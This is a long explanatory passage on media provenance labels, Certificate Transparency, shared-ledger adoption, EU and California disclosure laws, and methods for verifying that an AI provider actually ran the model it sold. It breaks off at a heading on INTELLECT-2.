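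The UK government began a trial in October 2026. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* says officials will sign some digital content over several weeks so that the public, journalists and fact-checkers can confirm its source. It directs people to Adobe's Inspect tool, which accepted Nikon's withdrawn certificate. Someone who suspects a fake government announcement on Instagram would have to save the picture and upload it to Inspect, and the manifest may well be gone by then. The trial is more useful to journalists, who can get the file from the government's own website.

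### What a missing credential tells a viewer

A viewer who finds no credential on a photo might reasonably wonder if it is fake. How suspicious she should be depends on two numbers. Let a be the share of authentic images that reach viewers with credentials, and b the share of fakes that do. A missing credential then multiplies the odds that an image is fake by

(1 − b) / (1 − a).

Suppose that no fakes have credentials, so b is zero, and that 100 of every 1,000 images are fake. If a is 0.0022, IPTC's July figure, about two of the 900 authentic images have credentials. Of the 998 images without credentials, 100 are fake, so a viewer who sees no credentials raises her estimate that the image is fake from 10% to 10.02%. If a is 0.9, only 90 authentic images lack credentials, so 100 of the 190 images without them are fake, and her estimate rises to about 53%.

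| Share of authentic images with credentials (a) | Odds of "fake" multiplied by | Chance that an image without credentials is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0022 | 1.002 | 10.02% |
| 0.107 | 1.12 | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18.2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 52.6% |

Even at 90%, nearly half of the images without credentials are authentic, so a missing credential gives viewers a reason to look more closely at an image but doesn't show that it is fake.

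The figure of 0.0022 makes the system look better than it is, because OpenAI signed at least six of IPTC's 15 images. Using the November figure instead changes the multiplier only to 1.005.

The second row is an estimate of what would happen if every camera signed every photo but websites kept treating metadata as they do now. About 10.7% of IPTC's lead images still had some metadata in September 2026. If manifests survived equally often, a missing one would still mean very little. Goedecke argues that the system needs both signing by default and platforms that keep the data. Both matter because a is the share of photos that start with credentials multiplied by the share of those that keep them. If both shares are 90%, a is 81% and the multiplier is about 5. If 90% of photos start with credentials but only 10% of those keep them, the multiplier is only 1.1.

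At present, b may well be higher than a, since AI companies sign many of their images and most cameras sign nothing. In that case the result reverses, and a missing credential makes a picture more likely to be real. The same reasoning applies to platform labels. LinkedIn labeled 67% of Indicator's AI files. If it labels hardly any authentic photos, a missing label there multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-generated by about 0.33. On Instagram, which labeled 14%, the multiplier is 0.86. But this holds only for people who leave the tags in place. Among people who remove them on purpose, b is close to zero, and the viewer learns nothing from a missing label. Viewers who have come to assume that unlabeled pictures are usually real, because honest AI users leave the tags in place, are easier for dishonest users to fool.

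A missing credential is much more informative if the viewer knows where the photo should have come from. If the Porto agency signs everything and its website preserves 99% of the manifests, an unsigned picture on that website deserves suspicion. The same inference is the useful part of what ANSA's chief executive claimed for his stickers. In both cases, it doesn't apply to copies on other sites.

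### How people read the labels

Many viewers don't notice labels. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) is based on interviews with 28 people in the US, 15 sighted and 13 blind or with low vision. Both groups often overlooked the platforms' own AI labels and relied instead on titles, descriptions and comments. The study is too small to estimate how common this is, but it suggests that viewers may miss a disclosure hidden in YouTube's description.

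People who do notice a label generally understand that it is about AI. In research cited by The Washington Post, Dilrukshi Gamage, Arosha Bandara and their team showed 911 participants social media posts with one of ten label designs or none. The labels made people more likely to believe the content was AI-generated. How much they trusted the label depended on its design, and the labels didn't change whether people wanted to like, comment on or share a post.

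Camera credentials are harder to understand, because they describe a file's history without indicating whether to believe it. In the main experiment on them, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues tested 595 people in the US and UK. The study predates C2PA's trust list and the phones that support the standard. Provenance information often made participants doubt deceptive images, as its designers had hoped, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several pictures. But when the information was incomplete or invalid, participants sometimes disbelieved honest images too, confusing the reliability of the record with that of the picture. Parsons was one of the researchers, so Adobe has known about this problem for some time.

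*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that viewers may also take a credible record as proof that the content is true, and that wording, placement and the treatment of missing credentials all affect whether they do. For example, a viewer could believe a staged flood was real because its credentials gave a "Trusted" result.

Experiments on AI labels are more recent and larger, and they suggest that labels lower trust more reliably than they improve judgment. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of nearly 3,900 UK adults, which makes it more representative than most studies of this kind. Participants rated a news article about a proposed policy as less accurate if it had an AI label. The label also made them less interested in the policy, but it didn't change their support for it or make them more worried about misinformation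 in general.

In Altay and Gilardi's experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK, an AI label lowered belief in a headline whether it was true or false, and whether a person or a program had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Many participants assumed that an AI label meant AI had written the whole article.

If a label reduces belief in true and false content equally, people become more skeptical without getting better at telling the two apart. For example, if people believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, a label that lowers both figures by five points leaves the gap at 30 points.

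For images, the most informative study is *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), which surveyed more than 1,300 people in the US and EU after a round of focus groups. It paired accurate and inaccurate claims with human-made or AI-generated pictures. Labels on AI pictures made people less likely to believe both accurate and inaccurate claims. Once some pictures had labels, participants also found inaccurate claims more credible when they came with an unlabeled human-made picture. So a real photo of a flood in Porto, falsely captioned as Lisbon, would be more convincing in a feed where other images carry AI labels, even if the platform had labeled every AI image correctly.

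People who see warnings on some items tend to treat the rest as if someone had checked them, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. On a platform that misses most AI images, viewers would tend to treat those images as checked too.

Viewers also have trouble rejecting wrong labels. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found that people judging faces had no reliable way to dismiss the information in an incorrect label. The study concludes that labels should be based on verifiable provenance instead of a program's guess about the finished picture. This is a good reason to prefer signed manifests to AI detectors, provided the manifest reaches the platform.

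Much less is known about whether people would trust authentic photos less if many other photos had a "taken with a camera" label and these did not. According to the same study, researchers have yet to test whether labeling human-made content lowers confidence in unlabeled content. The closest evidence is from the 2023 experiment, in which gaps in the record made some people reject honest images, but those images did have a record. A controlled test would be fairly easy to run.

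## Why some shared records became compulsory and others closed

Camera makers and news publishers have each been waiting for the other to adopt Content Credentials. Most shared verification records have this problem. A record is worthwhile only when many issuers write to it and many readers check it, but the first members have to pay while it is still nearly empty.

Suppose ten news agencies could share a record of their photos. Joining costs each agency $100,000 a year, and it gains $20,000 a year for every other member whose photos it can check. An agency that joins alone loses $100,000 a year. With six members, each breaks even, and with ten, each comes out $80,000 ahead. So no agency wants to join first, even though all ten would want to stay once they had joined. A sponsor could bring them all in by covering the early members' combined losses, which peak at $180,000 a year when three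 have joined. Otherwise someone has to make membership compulsory.

Civil relied on a sponsor, and the sponsor ran into trouble. Certificate Transparency, the public record of website certificates, became compulsory.

### The DigiNotar breach

Browsers check a website's identity with a certificate issued by a certificate authority, and Content Credentials use the same kind of certificate. According to Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*, browsers trust several hundred authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any domain name, so an attacker has to break into only one.

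In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates. In late August, someone used one of them to intercept the connections of users in Iran. DigiNotar had known about the breach since at least 19 July but had told nobody who could have protected those users. Its records were incomplete, so the full number of fraudulent certificates may never be known. When DigiNotar's certificates were revoked, Dutch government services that depended on them failed too, and people couldn't buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September.

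A website's owner had no way to find out whether an authority had issued a certificate in the site's name. Laurie and his colleagues at Google wanted every authority to publish every certificate it issued, so that owners could check.

### How the logs work

The authorities publish their certificates in transparency logs, which are public append-only records that outsiders can audit. Known operators run them, without a token. If the news agency in Porto needs a certificate for its website, the process runs like this:

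1. The certificate authority checks that the agency controls the domain and drafts a "precertificate" with the details.
2. It sends the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. The technical name for the promise is a signed certificate timestamp.
4. The authority puts these promises into the final certificate and gives it to the agency.
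5. A reader's browser looks for promises from enough recognized logs, usually two or three. If they are missing, it shows an error page and refuses to load the site.
6. Programs called monitors read the new log entries and alert the agency to any certificate for its domain. If the agency didn't ask for that certificate, it can demand that the authority revoke it.

Google originally wanted each certificate to contain proof that it was included in a log. But a log is kept as several copies, and the order of entries must match across them before anyone can compute the proof. That could take hours or days, and certificate authorities refused to wait. Certificates instead carry a promise of inclusion, which a log can issue in a fraction of a second.

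Each log is a Merkle tree, and the log's operator signs the root. An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the tree, and works like the proof for the dam video. A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log held four certificates yesterday, with the root 4b7d, and the operator adds two today. The new root is made by joining 4b7d to the combined hash of the two new certificates and hashing the result. A monitor that saved 4b7d needs only that combined hash to recompute today's root. If the operator had removed or changed one of the first four certificates, the recomputed root would not match the signed one.

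Google also considered a design based on Bitcoin. Laurie objected to the energy use and the need to trust whoever controls the consensus. He added that such a design has "no mechanism for verification", which seems too strong, since anyone can check a Merkle proof against a block. A better argument for logs with known operators is that browsers can stop accepting a misbehaving log.

### How browsers made logging compulsory

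Chrome started with a small group, "extended validation" certificates, for which authorities check the applicant's identity more thoroughly. It planned to require logging for these from January 2015, and authorities responsible for more than 94% of certificates had already agreed to take part. Chrome extended the rule to all new certificates from 30 April 2018 (Böck, *Certificate Transparency Logging Is Now Mandatory*), and Apple followed that October (DigiCert). An authority that refused would have been selling certificates that didn't work in the most popular browsers, so it no longer mattered whether the authority found the log useful.

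TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) counts 10.94 billion certificates logged in the first quarter of 2026, or about 120 million a day. The number of different certificates is probably much lower, because authorities send each one to several logs.

Running logs at this scale used to be expensive. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues more than half of all certificates, was paying nearly $1 million a year in cloud costs for its logs. One six-month section took up 7 to 10 terabytes. A newer design replaces the large database with ordinary files that are easy to copy. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that the first log of this kind costs about $10,000 a year to run.

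### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The logs record the certificates an authority issues, but someone still has to read them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up websites' numerical addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission, apparently for internal tests. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what happened next.

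All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after a post on the forum Hacker News. Its staff mishandled two direct reports before a message on a mailing list got their attention. Fina had already revoked nine of the certificates, and it revoked the other three the next day. One of those had been usable for more than three months.

Cloudflare runs its own log and offers its customers a monitoring service. That service didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses, and it produced so many other alerts that Cloudflare hadn't switched it on for all its own domains. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Apple and Mozilla didn't trust Fina by default, although Microsoft did. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't require certificates to be logged, so Cloudflare was lucky that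 Fina had logged these.

### Who checks the logs

The system also depends on a few log operators. Treitz (2026) found in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that the major browsers with published policies each trust only seven or eight. Certificate authorities could spread the risk by using more of them, but Valsorda (2026) found in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* that only Let's Encrypt did so evenly. Most others relied on logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, and the last two are certificate authorities themselves.

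Laurie expected browsers to check later whether a log had added a certificate as promised. Treitz found that no major browser requests an inclusion proof, partly because the request would reveal to the log which site the user was visiting. A dishonest log operator could therefore help a dishonest certificate authority by signing a promise to add a certificate and never adding it. The browser would accept the certificate, and no monitor would find it.

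Google has Chrome send it a random sample of promises from users who have agreed to this, and checks them against the logs. Treitz's formal analysis found that such auditing removes the need to assume an honest log. Laurie's earlier proposal, in which browsers and websites compare the roots they have seen, still requires that assumption because it can expose a log that shows different trees to different people, but not one that shows everybody the same incomplete tree. The auditing works better, but it gives another job to Google, which already makes the most popular browser and runs some of the main logs.

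Chrome is now testing a new type of certificate that builds logging into the issuing process, according to *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026).

### Why photos are harder

Certificate Transparency needed hundreds of certificate issuers to take part. Browser makers could compel them because they already kept lists of accepted issuers and could remove any that broke the rules. Photos are harder to control this way because anyone with a phone can take them.

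Browsers could also reject unlogged certificates with little disruption, because the rule applied only to new certificates and an authority could comply by changing its own software, without any work by the websites. A social network that required a manifest with each photo would have to reject nearly every photo uploaded to it.

Users don't have to interpret anything either. Laurie made this a requirement because people don't understand certificate warnings. With Content Credentials, viewers have to decide what "edited" means and whether the signer is trustworthy.

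The biggest difference is probably that a log entry records only that a certain authority issued a certificate for a certain name, and the owner of the name knows whether that was authorized. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a flood photo captioned "Lisbon this morning". The agency could watch for photos that carry its name, but it can't know whether every caption about a flood is true.

C2PA could still borrow part of the system by logging the certificates it relies on. Nikon could then find out if an authority had issued a certificate in its name to an impostor. Logging wouldn't have revealed the bug in the Z6III, because the certificates involved were genuine. Laurie also suggested logging trusted timestamps, so people wouldn't have to take a time-stamping authority's word for the date. Some developers now use transparency logs for signatures on AI models.

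### TradeLens

Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping company, launched TradeLens with IBM in 2018. TradeLens was a consortium blockchain that recorded trade documents and container movements so carriers, ports, customs offices and importers could work from the same information. Members could see only the records they had permission to view.

Ports and customs authorities signed up to TradeLens quickly, but by October 2018 only one carrier besides Maersk had joined, Pacific International Lines, the 17th largest. Importers use several carriers, so a ledger without Maersk's big competitors was of limited use to them. Marvin Erdly, who ran TradeLens at IBM, admitted in CoinDesk's *IBM and Maersk Struggle to Sign Partners to Shipping Blockchain* that "without that network, we don't have a product".

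The rivals were worried about control. They asked who would own the intellectual property and were told that Maersk and IBM would. The Register's *IBM struggles to sign up shipping carriers to blockchain supply chain platform* (2018) quotes Hapag-Lloyd's chief executive, Rolf Habben Jansen, who wanted an industry platform and "not just a platform for Maersk and IBM".

Most of the big carriers joined anyway. CMA CGM and MSC connected their systems in October 2020 and began helping to validate the blockchain. Connecting took more than a year and "considerable investment", according to IBM's *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers* (2020). Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express followed. By June 2021, TradeLens had more than 300 members, including five of the six largest carriers, according to IBM's *Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express Complete TradeLens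 Integration* (2021). It eventually processed over 70 million containers, according to ISG's *Foundational Blockchain Founders as TradeLens Shuts Down*.

In November 2022, Maersk and IBM announced that they were closing TradeLens. Maersk (2022) said that the platform worked but had not achieved "full global industry collaboration", and that it wasn't commercially viable. The lack of collaboration is only partly convincing as a reason, given how many competitors had joined. TradeLens seems to have had enough members to be useful, but too few who would pay for it.

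Bertrand Chen, who ran a rival shipping blockchain called GSBN, explained the TradeLens shutdown in Ledger Insights' *Shipping network GSBN responds to TradeLens blockchain shutdown*. He said Maersk had funded TradeLens alone, and the industry still saw it as Maersk's product. Its main attraction was container tracking, which start-ups could offer without a blockchain, and investors funded those start-ups generously during the pandemic shipping boom. Chen had an obvious interest in criticizing a competitor's business model, since GSBN was a nonprofit with eight backers. But Najati heard similar complaints from the 12 experts interviewed for *Exploring the failure factors of blockchain adopting projects*. One said that companies were reluctant to share data with a for-profit business and doubted they would get enough in return. Others blamed the complicated technology.

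A container without a TradeLens record could still sail, so no carrier had to join. A bill of lading is the document that gives control of a cargo, and Chen thought banks might eventually force the industry to adopt electronic ones by requiring them for loans. But the banks were waiting for one system to win because they didn't want to support 15 different ones.

### What the law now requires

For media, governments could play the browsers' role by making labels compulsory. The EU and California have started to do so through Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and the California AI Transparency Act. The table shows the main duties as of December 2026.

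| Who | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of AI generators | Mark output so that software can detect it (since 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market) | Embed hidden disclosures, offer visible ones and provide a free detection tool (since 2 August 2026) |
| Those who publish AI content | Label deepfakes and AI text on matters of public interest (since 2 August 2026) | No general duty in this act |
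| Large platforms | No separate duty in Article 50 | Detect provenance data, show it to users and leave it in place (from 1 January 2027) |
| Camera makers | No duty in Article 50 | Let users of new devices embed a hidden record of origin (from 1 January 2028) |

The extra four months that the EU gave existing systems (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026) have just ended. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, from June 2026, explains how to comply. It says that following the code is voluntary but the duties are mandatory. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

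California's rules for AI generators apply to services with more than one million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). They cover images, video and audio, while the EU's rules also cover text. California's platform rules apply to social networks, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users, according to the National Law Review.

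California's platform rule addresses the most obvious failure so far, which is that platforms remove credentials. According to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), the rule requires platforms to let users view or download the credential data instead of removing it. Late amendments removed several proposed duties for platforms and camera makers, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* analysis.

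The duties already in force mainly help people recognize AI content from companies that follow the law. They do little for a photographer who wants to prove that a flood was real. California's camera rule could help, but it starts in 2028 and applies only to new devices, and people keep cameras for years.

Chrome rejects an unlogged certificate before the page loads, but a regulator can't screen posts that way and would normally investigate after one has spread. The threat of a fine also works much less well on an anonymous person who runs an AI model at home and removes the mark than on a company with a lot of revenue.

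Compulsory labels could also endanger the people who make authentic videos. Masnick cites a warning from WITNESS that a government could require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry verified credentials. This would require no change to C2PA's standard. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules, so its concern is how governments might use them. Website certificates carry less of this risk because they usually identify sites that are already public.

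### Do the laws expect too much?

The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* argues that the new laws assume more than the technology can deliver. California wants hidden disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but Young and colleagues at Microsoft found that amateurs can remove visible watermarks and skilled attackers can remove invisible ones. They warn that releasing unreliable systems too soon could damage trust in all of them, and want legal requirements to rise gradually as the methods improve.

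One reply is that California requires durable disclosures only as far as is technically feasible. Another is that a label can be useful even if experts can remove it. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley who wasn't involved in the Microsoft study, said that industry-wide adoption of its recommendations would make it "significantly harder" to deceive the public, although governments and skilled individuals could still get around them.

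Farid is probably right about casual fakes, because many come from people who wouldn't bother to remove a mark. But he was talking about the whole industry adopting Microsoft's methods, and Microsoft itself hasn't made a binding commitment to use them. The words "technically feasible" also make the law harder to enforce. A browser can instantly count a certificate's signed promises, while a regulator or court would have to decide whether a company could reasonably have made its watermark stronger.

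## Checking AI outputs without one trusted authority

Labels and watermarks can show that an AI system made something, but people who rely on an AI system's answer usually need to know more. Suppose the agency in Porto pays for access to a language model, gives it the water company's 40-page log for 3 March and asks whether the company sent a warning before it opened the dam. The model replies, "Yes, at 8:40." The agency might want to check three claims:

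- An AI system produced the reply.
- The model that the agency paid for computed it from the agency's question and log.
- The reply is correct.

The second claim can fail when providers take shortcuts to save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several, including using a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights less precisely, cutting off part of the log and reusing the answer to a similar question. The agency would rarely notice these from the reply alone. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service could secretly swap the model, or an attacker could tamper with the reply on its way to the user.

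Researchers have developed four main methods for checking the second claim, but none of them checks the third. For example, if the log shows 9:40 and the model answers "Yes, at 8:40", a proof that the model computed that answer is still valid.

### Why two honest computers can disagree

Running the same model again on the same input and comparing the replies often fails as a check because of rounding. Language models use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

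A graphics processor (GPU) splits a large sum into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the chip, the software version and how many requests it is handling. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different total. If "Yes" and "No" are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model chooses. Every later word depends on that choice, so two computers that run the same model correctly can produce quite different replies to the same prompt.

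Repeating the work also takes a lot of computation, and checkers have a reason to skip it. *VeriLLM* (2025) calls this the verifier's dilemma. If nearly every provider is honest, a checker who always answers "correct" without looking will almost always be right.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a computation correctly without revealing secret inputs, such as a model's weights. The process has five steps:

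1. The provider converts the model into a version that uses only whole numbers, with an exact rule for every rounding.
2. It publishes a commitment to the weights, which can be as simple as the root of a Merkle tree.
3. It runs the model on the agency's request, records the intermediate results and commits to those too.
4. A hash of everything committed so far supplies random numbers that the provider can't choose. The provider uses them to build a proof that the intermediate results fit together.
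5. The agency's software checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the reply. It doesn't need the model.

The random numbers make the check much cheaper than the computation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the provider says that it multiplied A by B and got C:

| Table | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
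| B | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |
| C | 4, 6 | 10, 12 |

The checker picks two random numbers, say 5 and 7. It multiplies B by them to get 10 and 26, then multiplies A by those to get 62 and 134. Multiplying C by 5 and 7 also gives 62 and 134, so C passes. If the provider had changed the 12 in C to 13, the last number would have been 141 instead of 134. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, recomputing C the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million. Real proof systems use more elaborate versions of the idea, which also hide or compress the tables.

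In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a new proof system and compares it with zkLLM, from 2024, and FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

| System | Model | Tokens processed | Proving time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 seconds | 2.6 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 44 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 | 397.5 seconds | 41 |
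| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 | 223 seconds | 110 |

Each test used a single GPU, but the GPUs were of different types. FlashProve's model also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, so it takes less computation to prove than its total size suggests.

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model, and about 90 times as long as running an ordinary compressed version of the same model. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to read the prompt. Pogorelec (2026) reports a similar range of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. At Solberg's prices, a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, which would be too much for casual chat but little for a medical or legal question.

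The proof covers the whole-number model, so a provider that wants to prove what it served has to serve that version, which is slightly worse than the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 assigns the highest probability to the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For two newer Qwen models, Sable's versions score at most 1.7 points lower than the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

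Sable and FlashProve also prove different things. Sable covers the whole reply, including any random choice of words and the point where the model stopped. But its proofs leak enough information to reveal the weights after about 19,000 proofs, and a typical proof is 135 megabytes. FlashProve hides the weights and needs about 19 megabytes, but by default each proof checks only one token. It also can't detect that a provider cut a reply short. A company with a secret model would want both Sable's coverage and FlashProve's privacy, but neither system offers both yet.

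noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the start-up Attestable announced a $20 million funding round in August 2026 and said it had solved a problem people considered impossible. Its proofs for Gemma 4 31B ran at 53 tokens per second on 16,000-token inputs, close to Sable's speed. But the system is hard to assess because, as of 12 August, Attestable hadn't named its proof system or published anything that would let outsiders repeat the test.

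Song's method aims to prove what the provider's normal software did, rather than replacing it with a whole-number version. The provider records the computation as it happens, and a proof then checks randomly chosen pieces, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider that skips just under half of the work can still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and require about 6.6 times as much computation. The largest complete test for which the paper's summary gives a time used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

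All of these proofs depend on the commitment. If a provider commits to a cheap model and sells it under an expensive model's name, every proof will pass. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment for an open model, but if the model is secret, somebody would have to test it. A transparency log would let customers check that they had all received the same commitment, though it couldn't show that the model is good.

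### Verde, a dispute over one operation

Verde avoids the cost of a proof by hiring two providers and working out who is wrong if they disagree. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, designed it at the company Gensyn. For the dam question, it would run like this:

1. The agency gives the same open model, question and log to two providers. One replies "Yes" and the other "No".
2. The providers compare hashes of their work to find the first step, such as the choice of a particular word, where their results differ.
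3. For that step, each sends a list of hashes covering the inputs and outputs of every operation.
4. A referee finds the first operation with the same inputs but different outputs, recomputes it and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

The referee does about a hundredth of the work of running the model. It could be the agency's own computer or a smart contract.

Rounding differences could make two honest providers disagree, and the referee would then reject one of them. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote software that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. With it, large multiplications take up to 30% longer, and a Llama model with a billion parameters takes about 60% longer. Using two providers brings the total computing time for that model to roughly 3.2 times normal.

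The Verde paper estimated in February 2025 that producing a cryptographic proof took at least 10,000 times as much computation as the task itself. The newer systems have reduced this to less than 100 times. Verde still needs much less computation, but the gap is small enough that some customers may prefer a proof that doesn't depend on an honest provider.

Verde guarantees the right result only if at least one provider is honest. If both providers return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute, so the error goes undetected. The two providers may also be one company using two names, a small Sybil attack. Since each provider needs the weights, a company that keeps its model secret can't use Verde with outside providers.

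### TOPLOC, a fingerprint of the computation

TOPLOC tolerates rounding differences instead of preventing them. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, use the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a word. The method works like this:

1. While the model writes, the provider looks at the activations in the last layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of them for each token.
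2. Every 32 tokens, it picks the 128 largest and notes their positions.
3. It packs them into a polynomial, a formula that gives the right value for each position. The result takes up 258 bytes.
4. The checker runs the same model over the question and the finished reply, finds the 128 largest activations again and compares them with the fingerprint, allowing for small differences.

The method uses large activations because rounding affects them less. A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its rough size. In 2,000 test runs, the exponent was identical for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

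A 2,000-token reply needs only about 16 kilobytes of fingerprints. Checking the reply is also much faster than writing it, because the provider has to produce tokens one at a time, while the checker already has them all and can process them together.

Ong and colleagues tested their method on three open models with 8 to 10 billion parameters. It detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. They chose the limits for acceptable differences after seeing the errors in these tests, so the method could do worse on new chips or much larger models.

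They also overstate how long proofs take to check. They write that checking a zkLLM proof for the 13-billion-parameter Llama takes 803 seconds, which would add up to 18 days for a 2,000-token reply. But Solberg lists the 803 seconds as the time to create the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a zkLLM checking time of 2.36 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter version.

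TOPLOC's main limitation is that the checker must have the model and the full prompt. A fingerprint alone also doesn't show which model wrote the reply, because a provider could write it with a cheap model and then run the expensive model over the finished text to get a valid fingerprint. The checker therefore needs a second test of whether the expensive model would plausibly have produced that text.

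### Attestation by trusted hardware

With hardware attestation, the customer relies on the chip's manufacturer:

1. When the server starts, a protected part of the chip hashes the software as it loads.
2. The chip signs the hash with a private key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The agency's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the published hash of the approved software.
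4. If they match, the agency encrypts its question so that only the protected software can read it.

The hash has to cover the weights as well, or the approved software could load a different model. Attestation should take much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because the model runs at close to its normal speed and nobody has to compute a proof of each step. Attestation also works for secret models.

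Like a camera that signs its photos, this can fail through stolen keys or faulty software. The company running the server, whose honesty the customer wants to check, also has physical access to the chip. According to noze, NVIDIA's documentation for its H100 chips says that "sophisticated physical attacks" are out of scope.

Google's Private AI Compute already uses attestation. It gives a server credentials only after checking the server's software against "internal reference values". This protects users against a tampered server, but Google keeps the values, so users must still trust Google at that step.

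| Method | What the checker needs | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The commitment, request, reply and proof | About 41 to 93 times the normal computation | The provider committed to the wrong model |
| Verde | Two providers with the model | About 3.2 times the normal computation | Both providers are dishonest |
| TOPLOC | The model and the full prompt | One fast run of the model per check | Changes are too small to detect |
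| Hardware attestation | The manufacturer's key and the approved hash | Special chips | Someone breaks into the chip or steals its key |

### Bittensor pays for agreement

Bittensor, a blockchain network launched before most of these methods existed, pays participants for AI work based on scores from other participants. It is divided into "subnets", each with its own task, such as translation. "Miners" do the work and "validators" score it. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) reports that miners and validators each get 41% of the new tokens, and the subnet's creator gets 18%.

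The software combines the scores using a stake-weighted median, the point with half of the stake on either side, and cuts higher scores down to it. In this invented example, four validators score one miner:

| Validator | Share of stake | Score | Score after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bruno | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 20% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Duarte | 15% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The median is 0.5, so Ana can't raise a friend's score on her own. The miner's final score is 0.435, the stake-weighted average of the last column. But if Ana had 55% of the stake, her 0.9 would be the median, and the other three scores would be the ones that deviate from it.

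Validators earn more if their scores are close to the median, so they have the same reason to follow the majority as token holders who vote on prediction markets. Rewarding agreement also makes copying profitable. Suppose a validator named Duarte spends $500 a month testing miners and finds a problem that the others missed. He loses part of his reward for giving a low score. If he had submitted last round's median instead, he would have saved the $500 and probably earned more. Hiding scores until everyone has submitted them would prevent him from copying the current round, but copying last round's scores may work nearly as well if miners' quality changes slowly.

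Lui and Sun examined 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. That figure overstates the concentration of voting power because it includes miners, who don't score anyone. Among validators alone, the top 1% held 66%.

Miners' rewards also correlated much more strongly with their stake (0.5 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with their performance (0.1 to 0.3). But "performance" here means how much validators trust a miner, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't have shown that the best work earned the most.

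In February 2025, Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets. The 64 largest validators used to decide each subnet's share, which now depends on the stakes in the subnets. This may spread power more widely, but it doesn't in itself give validators a better reason to test miners carefully.

Lui and Sun, who work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, propose two further changes. One would limit how much of a wallet's stake counts, but a large holder could get around the limit by splitting the stake among several wallets. The other would pay validators more for agreeing with the median. They think this would discourage copying, but it seems more likely to encourage it, since a validator who copies the median agrees with it almost perfectly.

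### INTELLECT-2 checks the computation

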